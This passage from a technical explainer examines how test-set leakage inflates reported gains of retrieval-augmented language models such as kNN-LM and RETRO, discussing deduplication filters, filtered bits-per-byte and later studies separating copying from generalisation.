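The example assumes that the ordinary model gains 0.3 nats from training on the leaked text. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a gain of that size took about 16 copies. A single copy is hard even to detect. When they compared the model with the control run, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, they recognised only 3.8% of the documents inserted once.

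One reason is that each training step changes the weights only slightly and is computed from many texts at once. In the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, every update combined 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a short document was in only one of the 512. Later updates overwrite much of the effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the loss on a batch of training data changed sharply right after the model trained on it, then returned to the level of a model that had never seen it.

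A model's storage space is also limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which can only be memorized. A model with one billion parameters could therefore store 3.6 billion bits. Spread evenly over 4 trillion training tokens, this is less than a thousandth of a bit per token, whereas recording a token with a loss of 3.0 nats takes about 4.3 bits. Repeated text gets more of the capacity, but most passages that occur once cannot be stored word for word. A kNN-LM datastore keeps every token, but Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that it would need 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

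Looking up the training text helps a model more than memorising it, even completely. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation, until its loss on the WikiText-103 training set reached zero. Mixing this model's predictions with the original model's lowered validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also reports very little benefit from mixing in an overfitted model. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that memorising everything damages the model's ability to tell which contexts are similar. The datastore preserves that ability, so it can find the Anzac Day passage even though a few words differ.

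"Generalization through Memorization" (Khandelwal et al., 2020) compares training on text with retrieving from it. A model trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia had a test perplexity of 15.17. A model trained on only 100 million of those tokens had a perplexity of 19.59 alone and 13.73 when it searched a datastore of all 3 billion. The paper concludes that retrieving from a corpus can work better than training on it. Leakage could explain part of this result, because whole articles were held out for testing but any passages they share with other articles stayed in the datastore.

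### Removing shared passages from the datastore

In the best-known kNN-LM result, retrieval lowered perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set from 18.65 to 16.12. The datastore contained only the benchmark's standard training set, on which the model had also been trained. Retrieval therefore reused the model's training data, and it could have exposed test passages only if the standard split had left copies of them in the training articles.

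In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the gain came from shared passages. They searched the datastore for runs of at least eight words that also occur in the evaluation text, and removed the entries in a 200-token window centred on each match. They removed a whole window because an entry a few words after the match still has the copied passage in its context and can supply its continuation. They did not retrain the language model, so its own perplexity stayed the same.

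The experiment used WikiText-103 and PG-19, a collection of books. For PG-19, a new model was trained on 2,000 books, about 150 million tokens, and the datastore was built from the same books. Test perplexities were as follows.

| Test set | Without retrieval | Full datastore | Shared passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

With the full datastore, retrieval reduced perplexity by 13.6% on WikiText-103 and 13.8% on PG-19. After the shared passages were removed from the datastore, the reductions were 3.2% and 11.7%. About three quarters of the gain on WikiText-103 had therefore depended on shared passages, compared with about 15% on PG-19, even though the original gains were almost equal.

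kNN-LM's gain on clean encyclopedia text is probably larger than 3.2%. Eight shared words may be only a stock phrase, such as "is a species of moth in the family", and one match on it would remove 200 tokens of a legitimate article. Drozdov and colleagues do not report how much text they removed. They also did not try removing the same number of entries at random, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the smaller datastore. The clean gain on WikiText-103 therefore probably lies between 3.2% and 13.6%.

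Leakage can also make one retrieval method look better than another, even when both search the same datastore. Drozdov and colleagues developed a version of kNN-LM that sets λ separately for each prediction, according to how similar the closest neighbour is. With the full datastore, it lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50. After the shared passages were removed, the two versions scored 18.05 and 18.03. The variable λ probably helped with the full datastore because it could rise where a copy was available, relaxing the limit on copying. Its maximum was 0.95, at which a perfect copy would lower the loss on "Friday" to 0.05 nats.

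### Encyclopedia articles and books

Encyclopedia articles on related subjects often describe the same events, and editors can copy a paragraph from one article to another, as probably happened with the Anzac Day passage. Books by different authors share much less text. Drozdov and colleagues say this likely explains the different results, and note that earlier researchers had found considerable duplication in WikiText-103.

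Once longer matches were removed from the datastore, the useful similarities left in the books were mostly shorter and looser. In one example, a life of Napoleon describes theatres crowded "from pit to gallery". The search still found a novel with the phrase "from stall to gallery", and this overlap supplied the right word without being leakage.

In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem by changing the test set instead of the datastore. The training and test sets in the original WikiText-103 split share a lot of wording, so they made a new split from the training articles, testing on the documents with the largest share of word sequences that occur only once in the corpus. Their base model was GPT-2 XL, whose training data excluded Wikipedia. kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 (25%) on the original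 split and from 17.30 to 15.68 (9%) on the new one. The new test set favours unusual articles, so the second figure may understate the reduction for typical ones.

Results on the new split also cast doubt on a common explanation of why kNN-LM works. Khandelwal and colleagues had concluded from examples like "honour" and "Carmen" that it helps most with rare patterns. Nishida and colleagues found that, on the new test set, retrieval made predictions of rare words worse on average and helped mainly with frequent ones. Near-copies in the original split may have contributed to the earlier conclusion, because a copy supplies rare words as easily as common ones.

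*Infini-gram* (2024) combines a language model's predictions with those from a database search, which finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the database and predicts the word that followed it there. Before testing, *Infini-gram* removed every database document in which at least 80% of the 13-grams also occurred in the evaluation data. This filter catches reprints but can miss a long document that quotes a short test article in full, because most of the document's 13-grams don't occur in the evaluation data. With the filtered database of 1.8 trillion tokens, retrieval lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 13B on the Pile test set from 5.43 to 4.42, or 19%. Another approach is to test on text written after the datastore was complete.

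To rule out remaining leaks, the developers also tested on Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, after both source corpora were complete. The same kind of mixture lowered perplexity by 0 to 5%, depending on the month, and a more elaborate rule for weighting the two predictions lowered it by 3 to 17%. These smaller gains are consistent with leakage in the Pile result but do not prove it, because the Pile also contains code, emails and legal documents, in which long exact repetitions are common for legitimate reasons.

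## RETRO: leakage in a database of 1.75 trillion tokens

RETRO attends to its retrieved neighbours, so nothing limits how closely it can copy them. Its database holds about 1.75 trillion tokens from MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and code. This is several hundred times larger than the Wikipedia datastore that Khandelwal and colleagues searched with kNN-LM, and it probably contains copies of passages from any well-known public test set. Borgeaud and colleagues filtered the data before training, then measured how much of the retrieval gain depended on copies that the filter had missed.

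### How RETRO uses its neighbours

RETRO processes text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, each split into 32 chunks of 64. The database has one entry for each stored chunk. The key is a vector that BERT, an older language model, computes from the chunk, and the value is the chunk plus the 64 tokens that follow it.

To predict a new chunk, RETRO works as follows:

1. BERT computes a vector for the chunk that the model has just read.
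2. A search returns the entries whose keys lie closest to that vector. Borgeaud and colleagues used two neighbours per chunk in training and often ten or more in testing.
3. A small additional network encodes each neighbour together with its continuation.
4. The model attends to these encodings in every third layer, starting from the sixth, while it predicts the next 64 tokens.

The search uses only text the model has already processed, so it does not by itself reveal the next chunk. The first chunk of a sequence has no neighbours. Earlier neighbours can also influence later chunks through the model's ordinary attention to the preceding text, so one leaked neighbour can affect several chunks.

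RETRO gains more from the continuations than from the matching chunks. A version given only the matching chunks achieved 22% of the full retrieval gain, and one given only the continuations achieved 56%. RETRO's position encoding treats the neighbour and the input chunk as starting at the same point, so when the neighbour is a well-aligned copy, each token of its continuation lines up with the token to predict.

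During training, the model searches a database of 600 billion tokens taken from the training data, which may include the document it is currently reading. Without a restriction, a chunk's closest neighbour would often be the chunk itself, and its continuation would be the text the model has to predict. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore discard every neighbour that comes from the same document as the input.

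This rule checks only which document a passage comes from. If forty newspapers print the ferry report and the model is training on one copy, the rule excludes that copy and allows the other 39. Deduplication should remove most of them beforehand, but if near-copies remain, training rewards the model for copying them. This may partly explain why RETRO copies so well when it is tested on a leaked document.

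### A leaked biography

The validation set of WikiText-103 includes the Wikipedia article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe. The first chunk covers his date of birth and earliest roles and breaks off after "followed by his cinematic debut". When RETRO searched C4 for similar text, the first neighbour was a web page with the same biography. The page continued with "in 2001's The Tailor of Panama", his casting as Harry Potter and his first stage roles. Together, the neighbour and its continuation contained the entire second chunk of the test article, so the model could simply copy it. Nearly all of the third chunk was available in the same way.

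The copies were not perfect. WikiText-103 puts spaces around punctuation marks and replaces rare words with a placeholder, including the last word of the film title *Kill Your Darlings*. The second neighbour had "film debut" where the article has "cinematic debut". Borgeaud and colleagues report that loss still fell dramatically on the copied tokens. The texts diverged only in the fourth chunk, where they described Radcliffe's charity work differently. The web page had probably taken its text from another version of the article.

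### Two safeguards and their gaps

To limit leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues used MinHash to find and remove training documents whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a validation or test document was 0.8 or higher. They also removed the WikiText-103 validation and test articles from the Wikipedia part of their training data. Because they built the retrieval database from the same data, a document that got past both measures could leak into both the model's weights and the database.

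Deleting the Wikipedia articles did not remove copies on other websites. The Jaccard filter was supposed to catch those, but it compares whole documents, so it misses a fan page that copies only an article's opening. RETRO retrieves chunk by chunk, so it can still use such a page while predicting the copied opening.

Even a lightly edited copy of a whole document can fall below the threshold. If two documents of equal length share a fraction q of their 13-grams, their Jaccard similarity is q / (2 − q). A similarity of 0.8 requires q = 8/9, so at most one 13-gram in nine can differ. Changing a single word alters 13 of them, so one isolated change every 117 words brings a copy down to the threshold, and slightly more frequent changes let it through the filter. Wikipedia's editors can easily make that many changes between one version of an article and the next. Unless the filter first normalised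 the text, the placeholders and spacing in WikiText-103 would have lowered the similarity further. A filter on shared passages, such as the one Drozdov and colleagues later applied to kNN-LM's datastore, would have suited RETRO better.

The Jaccard filter may also have missed the Pile completely. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the original MassiveText, lists the test sets used for filtering as WikiText-103, C4, LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word) and Curation Corpus (a set of news summaries). It warns that the Pile appeared too late to be included in the filtering and may have leaked. RETRO used a multilingual version of MassiveText, and its developers do not list the test sets they filtered against, so it is unclear whether the warning applies to their results on the Pile.

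### WikiText-103 with larger databases

One experiment shows the effect of the missed copies especially clearly because only the database changed between tests. Borgeaud and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the WikiText-103 training set. They then froze its weights, added RETRO's retrieval layers and trained only those layers on the same training set, with Wikipedia as the retrieval database. They tested the resulting model with several databases.

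| Retrieval database | Tokens in the database | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline transformer) | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| MassiveText, 1% | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| MassiveText, 10% | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| MassiveText, 100% | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

The lowest earlier perplexity in Borgeaud and colleagues' comparison was 10.81, from Megatron, a model without retrieval. They attribute the perplexity of 3.92 partly to missed overlap. That overlap must have lowered the perplexity through the database, because the model that scored 3.92 was never trained on MassiveText.

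The size of a database matters less than its contents. Wikipedia helped more than a sample of MassiveText with over four times as many tokens, and C4 helped far more than a MassiveText sample of about the same size. Sampling may explain part of the second difference. If only one web page copies a test article, a random tenth of the collection has a one in ten chance of including that page, while the full collection always does. Copies that occur once or twice therefore have most of their effect when the database is complete, which fits the steep drop at the end. A complete database also contains more legitimately useful text, so the drop does not directly measure leakage.

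A rough calculation shows how much of the test set would have to be copied to explain the last result. A perplexity of 3.92 is a loss of 1.37 nats per token, compared with 2.94 when the model searches Wikipedia. If the larger database lowered the loss on copied tokens to 0.1 nats and left the loss on all others at 2.94, copied tokens would have to make up about 55% of the test set. The true share could be lower, because some of the extra text must have helped with uncopied passages too.

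### Filtered bits-per-byte

To find out how much of the gain survives without copies, Borgeaud and colleagues score the models on subsets of the test text that have less and less overlap with the training data. Their measure of overlap is the longest run of tokens that a test chunk C shares with any of its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, as a fraction of the chunk's length. With s tokens in the run and m in the chunk, it is

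r(C) = s / m

The search uses the test chunk itself as the query, but RETRO is given the neighbours of the preceding chunk when it predicts the test chunk. The search can therefore find copies in the training data whether or not the model retrieved them, and the measure works equally well for a model without retrieval.

For a limit α between 0 and 1, the filtered score uses only the chunks with r(C) ≤ α:

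bpb(α) = −Σ log₂ p(C) / Σ N(C)

Here p(C) is the probability that the model assigns to the chunk, given all its input so far, and N(C) is the chunk's length in bytes. At α = 1 every chunk is included, so the result is the ordinary bits-per-byte.

The published formula has no minus sign and does not state the base of the logarithm. Log-probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes the score positive, and base 2 expresses it in bits. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) include both in their version of the measure in *Uncheatable Eval*. They interpret −log₂ p as the number of bits an ideal compressor would need to store the text using the model's predictions.

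This example uses four invented chunks, each with 64 tokens and 256 bytes. Chunk A comes from a reprinted ferry report. Half of chunk B is a quotation that also appears in a stored essay, chunk C includes a 16-token stock phrase, and chunk D is almost entirely new. If the baseline assigns D a probability p of 2⁻²⁷², then log₂ p is −272 and the loss is 272 bits.

| Chunk | Longest shared run (s) | Overlap (r) | Loss without retrieval | Loss with retrieval |
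|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 tokens | 1.00 | 232 bits | 26 bits |
| B | 32 tokens | 0.50 | 252 bits | 148 bits |
| C | 16 tokens | 0.25 | 268 bits | 236 bits |
| D | 6 tokens | 0.09 | 272 bits | 256 bits |

With all four chunks, the baseline needs 1,024 bits for 1,024 bytes, which is 1.000 bits-per-byte. The retrieval model needs 666 bits, or 0.650. Lowering α to 0.5 removes chunk A and leaves 792 and 640 bits for 768 bytes. The full curve has four points:

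| Limit (α) | Chunks included | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Retrieval gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | B, C, D | 1.031 | 0.833 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | C, D | 1.055 | 0.961 | 0.094 |
| 0.125 | D | 1.063 | 1.000 | 0.063 |

Both scores worsen as α falls, but the retrieval model's score worsens much faster. Most of its measured gain came from chunks A and B, and its gain on new text is 0.063.

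The baseline's score can rise because it may have trained on some of the copied passages, and because chunks with a lot of shared wording are often formulaic and easy to predict. A single model's scores at different limits are measured on different texts, so the useful comparison is between the two models at the same α.

### Results with and without overlap

The four test sets differ greatly in how much text they share with the training data. According to Borgeaud and colleagues, C4 overlaps slightly, and chunks of WikiText-103 still occur in the training data even though its articles were removed. Curation Corpus and a set of Wikipedia articles from September 2021 have almost no overlap. The table gives unfiltered results for the largest model (7.5 billion parameters) and a baseline of nearly the same size. Both were pretrained on MassiveText, unlike the model in the WikiText-103 experiment.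 For WikiText-103, the reduction in loss is the reduction in log perplexity, which makes it comparable with the others.

| Held-out text | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (validation) | Perplexity | 10.65 | 2.22 | 66% |
| C4 | Bits-per-byte | 0.78 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Wikipedia, September 2021 | Bits-per-byte | 0.65 | 0.61 | 6% |
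| Curation Corpus | Bits-per-byte | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |

With retrieval turned off, RETRO scored about the same as the baseline on all four, so the differences come from the neighbours it retrieves at test time. On WikiText-103, retrieval mattered more than model size. The smallest RETRO, with 172 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 3.32, compared with 10.65 for a baseline with 7 billion parameters.

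The filtered curves for C4 and WikiText-103 have the same general shape as the invented example. Both kinds of model score better as α rises and more overlap is allowed, and RETRO improves faster. On Curation Corpus, RETRO's advantage is about the same at every α, as one would expect without leakage. The small size of that advantage is weak evidence about leakage, because Borgeaud and colleagues scored only the summaries, with the full news article already in the model's context, so retrieval had little to add.

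RETRO outperformed the baseline at every limit Borgeaud and colleagues tested, down to α = 0.125, where a 64-token chunk may share at most 8 consecutive tokens with its closest matches. They describe this as fewer than 8 tokens and consider it low enough to rule out local leakage. They conclude that "only a modest fraction" of RETRO's gains comes from test-set leakage and that the model can generalise from what it retrieves. They support this with curves but do not calculate the fraction.

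The conclusion assumes that such short overlaps are harmless, which *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund, Doostmohammadi et al., 2023) later challenged. The conclusion also fits some test sets much better than others. With the same model and database, retrieval reduced the loss by 66% on WikiText-103 but by 6% on the September 2021 set, although both consist of Wikipedia articles. If the reduction without leakage were also 6% on WikiText-103, leakage would account for about nine tenths of the gain there. The real share is probably smaller, because the database has more legitimate text about older subjects than about the events of September 2021, but it is still hard to call modest.

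The comparison with the baseline has another weakness, which α does not address. Both models trained on 419 billion tokens, sampled from a collection more than ten times that size. Based on the published sampling rates, an average web page had roughly a one-in-four chance of being used in training, but the retrieval database contained every page. The baseline had therefore probably not trained on any given leaked page, while RETRO could always retrieve it. The imbalance was greater for GitHub code, since training covered only about 6% of it. This may help explain why retrieval more than halved bits-per-byte on the Pile's GitHub section, from 0.420 to 0.199. Some of this gain comes from access to more code, though some may also come from leakage.

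Results for different database sizes on C4 also suggest that copies played a part. For the smallest RETRO, searching 360 billion tokens improved bits-per-byte from 0.98 to 0.92, searching 900 billion improved it to 0.88, and searching the full database improved it to 0.82. The last step did not quite double the database, but it added as much as the first 360 billion tokens. General text normally helps less and less as more is added, whereas the chance of finding a page's only copy grows in proportion to the size of the database. Lee and colleagues found that C4 validation examples often have near-duplicates elsewhere on the web. But a larger database also supplies better legitimate neighbours, and these figures cannot show how much of the gain came from copies.

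### Articles written after data collection

Because a filter can miss copies, Borgeaud and colleagues collected 23 Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the training data and the database were complete. The set includes articles on Hurricane Ida and the tennis player Emma Raducanu. New articles can still reuse old wording, so Borgeaud and colleagues also applied their overlap measure and excluded articles that relied heavily on templates.

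Retrieval improved bits-per-byte on these articles by 0.04 to 0.06 for all four model sizes. This is the best evidence in the paper that RETRO's gain does not come only from leakage, because it does not depend on the 8-token threshold. The results also suggest that retrieval helps less than the C4 results imply. A RETRO model with 425 million parameters did slightly better on C4 than a baseline with 7 billion, about 16 times its size, but on the new articles each of the three smaller RETRO models did slightly worse than the next larger baseline, which had between two and five times as many parameters.

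The neighbours for these articles show how retrieval can help legitimately. In the article on the novel *Great Circle*, for example, RETRO followed a chunk about the book's reception by retrieving passages about the reception of two other books, and both passages mentioned *Publishers Weekly*. The article's next chunk also cites a review in that magazine, and the loss on its name fell considerably. The model had learned from the neighbours what kind of information comes next in such an article and which magazine was likely to appear.

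Another example, the article on the 2020 Summer Paralympics, is less clearly free of leakage. It gives the dates planned for the Games before the pandemic delayed them, and RETRO found those dates in its neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues correctly present this as a fact retrieved from older text, but one of the neighbours has the same title as the test article and describes the Games as "upcoming", so it appears to be an earlier version of the article. Heavily revised articles are therefore a weaker test than new ones. An evaluator can avoid the problem by accepting only pages first created after the data was collected.

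Twenty-three articles are also a very small sample, and the results depend on which ones Borgeaud and colleagues chose. Excluding template-heavy articles may have made the estimate too low for Wikipedia as a whole, where recurring phrases are normal and a model may legitimately learn them.

Testing on later text also has problems. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites earlier findings that perplexity gets worse the further a text lies beyond the training period, and that a model's effective cutoff date often differs from the reported one. The first problem matters less when two models with the same training data are tested on the same articles. It can still reduce the measured gain from retrieval, because a database from early 2021 contains nothing about a hurricane that struck that August. The gain could be larger in everyday use with an up-to-date database. The second problem is more serious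 because text written after the reported cutoff may already be in the training data.

Some developers now update such tests regularly. Tan and colleagues collect newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code for each round of evaluation. In July 2026 they tested 80 models on 7,000 samples in 14 categories. They acknowledge that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete and that a model may have seen the same content elsewhere. The risk of leakage also grows as the test set ages, because later models may train on it. Retrieval can expose a model to the test set sooner, since developers can add new web pages to a database without retraining the model.

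## Later studies of RETRO: copying or generalisation

RETRO outperformed its baseline even on chunks that shared at most 8 consecutive tokens with stored text, and Borgeaud and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can generalise from its retrieved neighbours. But if the entire gain falls on the few tokens that a chunk shares with its neighbours, RETRO may only be copying shorter phrases. To check, Norlund and colleagues built their own version of the model and measured the gain token by token instead of chunk by chunk.

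### A smaller reimplementation

Neither RETRO's code nor MassiveText was public, so Norlund and colleagues rebuilt both from open sources. Their model has 425 million parameters, like one of the original RETRO models. Their dataset has 52 billion tokens, drawn from web pages, books, code and Wikipedia articles in the Pile and news from RealNews.

The model searched the training set during training, and the training and validation sets together during validation. The validation search excluded only passages from the document under test, so copies elsewhere in the validation set could also leak. Copies in the training set were probably the larger problem, because the validation set makes up only 0.3% of the searched text. Norlund and colleagues took their news articles from the RealNews split in which Lee and colleagues had found many near-duplicates.

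Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% on the whole validation set, by 42% on GitHub code, by only 3% on Wikipedia and by 7% on web pages. In the original RETRO model of the same size, retrieval from a database of 36 billion tokens lowered the loss on C4, which is also web text, by only about 2%. The test sets differ, and Norlund and colleagues' data may also have contained more copies of test text, since Borgeaud and colleagues had removed training documents that closely resembled test documents. Norlund and colleagues regard their results as a sign that their version works as intended.

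### Sorting tokens by overlap

Norlund and colleagues grouped validation tokens by n, the length of the longest run of tokens that ends at the given token and also appears in one of the neighbours available to the model. A token that appears in no neighbour has n = 0.

Suppose the held-out sentence is "The ferry terminal will close on Friday for repairs", and a neighbour contains "Officials said the ferry terminal will close on Monday for urgent repairs". If each word is a token and capitals are ignored, the groups are as follows.

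| Token | Longest shared run ending there | n |
|---|---|---|
| The | the | 1 |
| ferry | the ferry | 2 |
| terminal | the ferry terminal | 3 |
| will | the ferry terminal will | 4 |
| close | the ferry terminal will close | 5 |
| on | the ferry terminal will close on | 6 |
| Friday | none | 0 |
| for | for | 1 |
| repairs | repairs | 1 |

The count restarts after "Friday", because the neighbour has a different day, and again at "repairs", because the neighbour has "urgent" before that word.

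With retrieval on, the average loss fell steeply as n rose. At n = 5 it was 6% of the loss at n = 0. For example, if tokens without overlap had an average loss of 4.0 nats, those at n = 5 would have a loss of 0.24 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.79. Retrieval does not account for all of the drop, because the fifth word of a shared phrase is often easy to predict anyway, like "comment" after "did not immediately respond to a request for".

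Norlund and colleagues therefore also compared each token's loss with and without retrieval, which controls for how predictable the token is. Retrieval lowered the overall loss in every group with n of 1 or more, and from n = 3 upwards it made almost no tokens harder to predict. At n = 0 it helped some tokens and hurt others, and slightly raised the loss overall. Nearly all of the net improvement therefore came from tokens that also appear in a neighbour.

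This is a problem for the 8-token limit that Borgeaud and colleagues used. A chunk can pass that limit and still contain several shared runs of five or six tokens, on which RETRO's loss is already close to zero. A gain on such chunks does not show that the model did more than copy.

Some of the overlap was clearly duplication. Both the number of tokens in each group and the total gain jump between n = 64 and n = 65. The number of tokens jumps because, when a neighbour matches the whole preceding chunk and its continuation matches the next chunk, the first token of that next chunk already ends a run of 65 matching tokens. Norlund and colleagues conclude that such duplicates are common in their data.

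One main limit of their study is its scale. They used one of the smaller model sizes and a database about 3% as large as RETRO's. They point out that RETRO's gain stayed roughly constant across model sizes but grew strongly with database size.

The other limit is the baseline, which was the same model with its retrieval layers removed. Because the model always had neighbours during training, it may have learned to predict less well without them, which would exaggerate the gain from retrieval. The effect on average loss may be small, since the original RETRO with retrieval turned off scored about the same as its separate baseline. As in the original experiments, the model could also search far more text than it had trained on. Training covered only 6% of the training documents, not counting the neighbours the model read.

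### Leaked copies and legitimate evidence

Norlund and colleagues conclude that RETRO's gains come "almost exclusively" from copying, though in the abstract of the published version they use the milder phrase "to a very large extent". They also conclude that RETRO may be less able than its developers assumed to combine retrieved text with what it learned in training.

The sorting supports the claim about overlap better than the claim about generalisation, because a token's group depends on whether the correct token appears in a neighbour, regardless of how it got there. Suppose the model has to predict "Friday" in the ferry report. One neighbour might be a reprint of the report, and another might be a notice that the port authority issued a week earlier. Both contain "Friday", so the token counts as overlapping in either case. But only the reprint is a leak, since a retrieval database is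 meant to supply documents like the notice.

RETRO's own results include cases like the notice. For an article from September 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues report that the model predicted the name of a football team, Tyrone, much better because the name was in the older neighbours it retrieved. Norlund and colleagues' method would count the name as overlap. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, describes the same difficulty in question answering, where a reasoned answer and a verbatim copy get the same recall score if the answer is already in the context.

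The length of the shared run helps somewhat in telling a shared fact from a leaked copy. A fact in a differently worded sentence usually gives an n of 1 or 2, while a reprint gives long runs. But the port authority's notice could also contain a long run such as "the ferry terminal will close on Friday", and a newspaper's edits could break a leaked copy into shorter runs. Norlund and colleagues plot the total gain for each n but do not state what share came from short runs, so their result does not show how much of the gain could have come from facts.

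The small net loss at n = 0 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose that, without retrieval, a model gives a total probability of 0.3 to the words that appear in the neighbours and 0.7 to all other words. If the neighbours are relevant, a model that uses them well should raise the first figure, say to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the other words. If the probabilities of those words all shrink in proportion, the loss on each rises by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34 nats. Some increase in loss on words missing from the neighbours is therefore normal when a model uses evidence, whether or not that evidence is leaked.

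RETRO's developers can also cite similar results from a different model. In *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling*, Li, Guo and Kumar (2022) trained models on C4 with and without retrieval, which avoids the weakness in Norlund and colleagues' baseline. In training, they gave the model only retrieved passages that shared at most 8 consecutive tokens with the text to be predicted. In testing, they removed every chunk that exceeded this limit, 14.87% of the validation set. Retrieval still helped at every model size. The gains were largest for nouns and numbers and small for words such as prepositions and conjunctions. They were also largest for words that appeared in the retrieved text but not in the preceding input. One would expect this pattern if the model were taking facts and names from its sources, though copying shorter phrases could produce part of it.

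Li and colleagues also tested whether a question-answering version of their model used the retrieved passages. When its answer appeared in them, they deleted every passage containing that answer and ran the model again. In 2,765 of 3,354 cases, it gave a different answer, taken from the remaining passages. Its original answers were correct 51.5% of the time in these cases, compared with 35.4% otherwise. Copying is the right behaviour in this task, but the model still has to choose which words to copy.

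However, there is a good argument for Norlund and colleagues' view. Infini-gram can find a matching phrase and predict the next word by simple lookup, without understanding the text. If RETRO combined its neighbours with what it had learned in training, it should also get better at predicting words that can be inferred from a neighbour but don't appear in it. Suppose a neighbour reports that the terminal will close on 6 March for ten days, and the test article gives the reopening date as 16 March. A model that worked this out would predict "16", a token with n = 0, better with retrieval. Retrieval did help individual tokens in that group, so some gains of this kind may exist, but they were too small to outweigh the harm to others. Li and colleagues' results do not contradict this, since their largest gains were also on words in the retrieved text.

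Whether copying counts as generalisation therefore depends on what the model copies. Copying is a way of predicting a word, and whether it involves leakage depends on where the stored text came from. A model that takes a team's name from an old article and uses it in the right place in a new one is predicting new text better, even if the mechanism is simple, but a model that reproduces a reprint is not. Norlund and colleagues show that a gain on chunks with short overlaps does not prove generalisation, but they do not show that most of RETRO's gain came from leakage. Applying their sorting to articles first written after the database was complete would be a better test, because most of the overlap there would have to come from older facts and ordinary phrasing.

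### Neighbours that share meaning but little wording

Norlund and colleagues suggested training a model on neighbours with similar meaning but different words, so that it could not rely on copying. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) did something similar in *More Room for Language*. They used a language model to paraphrase about 400 million words of popular Wikipedia articles, then trained small models to fill in masked words in the original text, given the paraphrase. The paraphrases shared little wording with the originals, with a BLEU score of 13 out of 100.

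Samuel and colleagues then removed the retrieval component and tested what the models had learned. The largest model (98 million parameters) scored much lower than an ordinary model of the same size on recalling facts from Wikipedia (41.5 against 53.6). It did slightly better on most tests of grammar but worse at predicting the last word of long passages. Samuel and colleagues conclude that it had stored fewer facts in its weights because the paraphrases supplied those facts during training.

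This shows that a model can use a reworded source, but it doesn't rule out copying. When Samuel and colleagues left out names and numbers, the BLEU score between paraphrase and original fell from 13 to 7, so names and numbers made up much of the shared wording. The missing facts are often names, which the model could have copied from the paraphrase. The result also raises some doubt about Norlund and colleagues' baseline, since training with retrieval can evidently reduce what a model knows without retrieval. The effect is probably smaller in RETRO, because ordinary neighbours are much less reliable than paraphrases of the text to be predicted.

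Some evidence from kNN-LM also suggests that retrieval helps beyond copying wording. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), retrieval improved accuracy on contrasts between sentence structures. For relative clauses, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.84 in the version with more pretraining data. Stored sentences with similar wording could explain part of this gain, but copying affects a grammar test less directly than it affects perplexity.

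### Searching by shared words

If RETRO's gain comes mainly from shared words, searching for shared words directly should work better than comparing embeddings, the vectors computed from each chunk. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, using a RETRO model trained on the same 52-billion-token dataset.

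They first measured how well two kinds of similarity between a chunk and its neighbours predicted the reduction in perplexity on that chunk. The number of shared tokens had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the reduction, compared with 0.33 for embedding similarity. The gap was wider for the Pearson correlation, at 0.42 against 0.13. This comparison has the same weakness as Norlund and colleagues' sorting, because the count of shared tokens uses the text that the model has to predict, and a neighbour that contains more of that text will tend to help more.

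In their next, more informative experiment, they left the trained model unchanged and replaced only the search method at test time. The replacement, BM25, ranks stored chunks by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The query is still the preceding chunk, so the search does not use the text to be predicted.

| Search method | Perplexity | Reduction from no retrieval |
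|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 | – |
| Embeddings | 10.87 | 22% |
| Embeddings, reranked with BM25 | 10.46 | 25% |
| BM25 | 8.95 | 36% |

Perplexity with BM25 was 17.7% lower than with embeddings. The paper reports this difference as 13.7% because it divides by the perplexity without retrieval. A compromise that required less computation was to use BM25 only to rerank the 1,000 best results of the embedding search. This achieved about a fifth of full BM25 retrieval's improvement over embeddings, mainly because those 1,000 results contained only 22% of BM25's top four neighbours.

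Doostmohammadi and colleagues present BM25 as a better way to use the database as a memory, and it may well be for rare names and technical terms. But this word-based search is also good at finding leaked copies, because it gives rare words the most weight and a reprint of the ferry report contains the same place names and figures as the original. The paper has no scores for chunks with little overlap, so the 36% could include more leakage than the 22%. An evaluator who chose a search method by its perplexity on a leaky validation set might choose the one that finds test text most reliably.

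### Capping overlap during training

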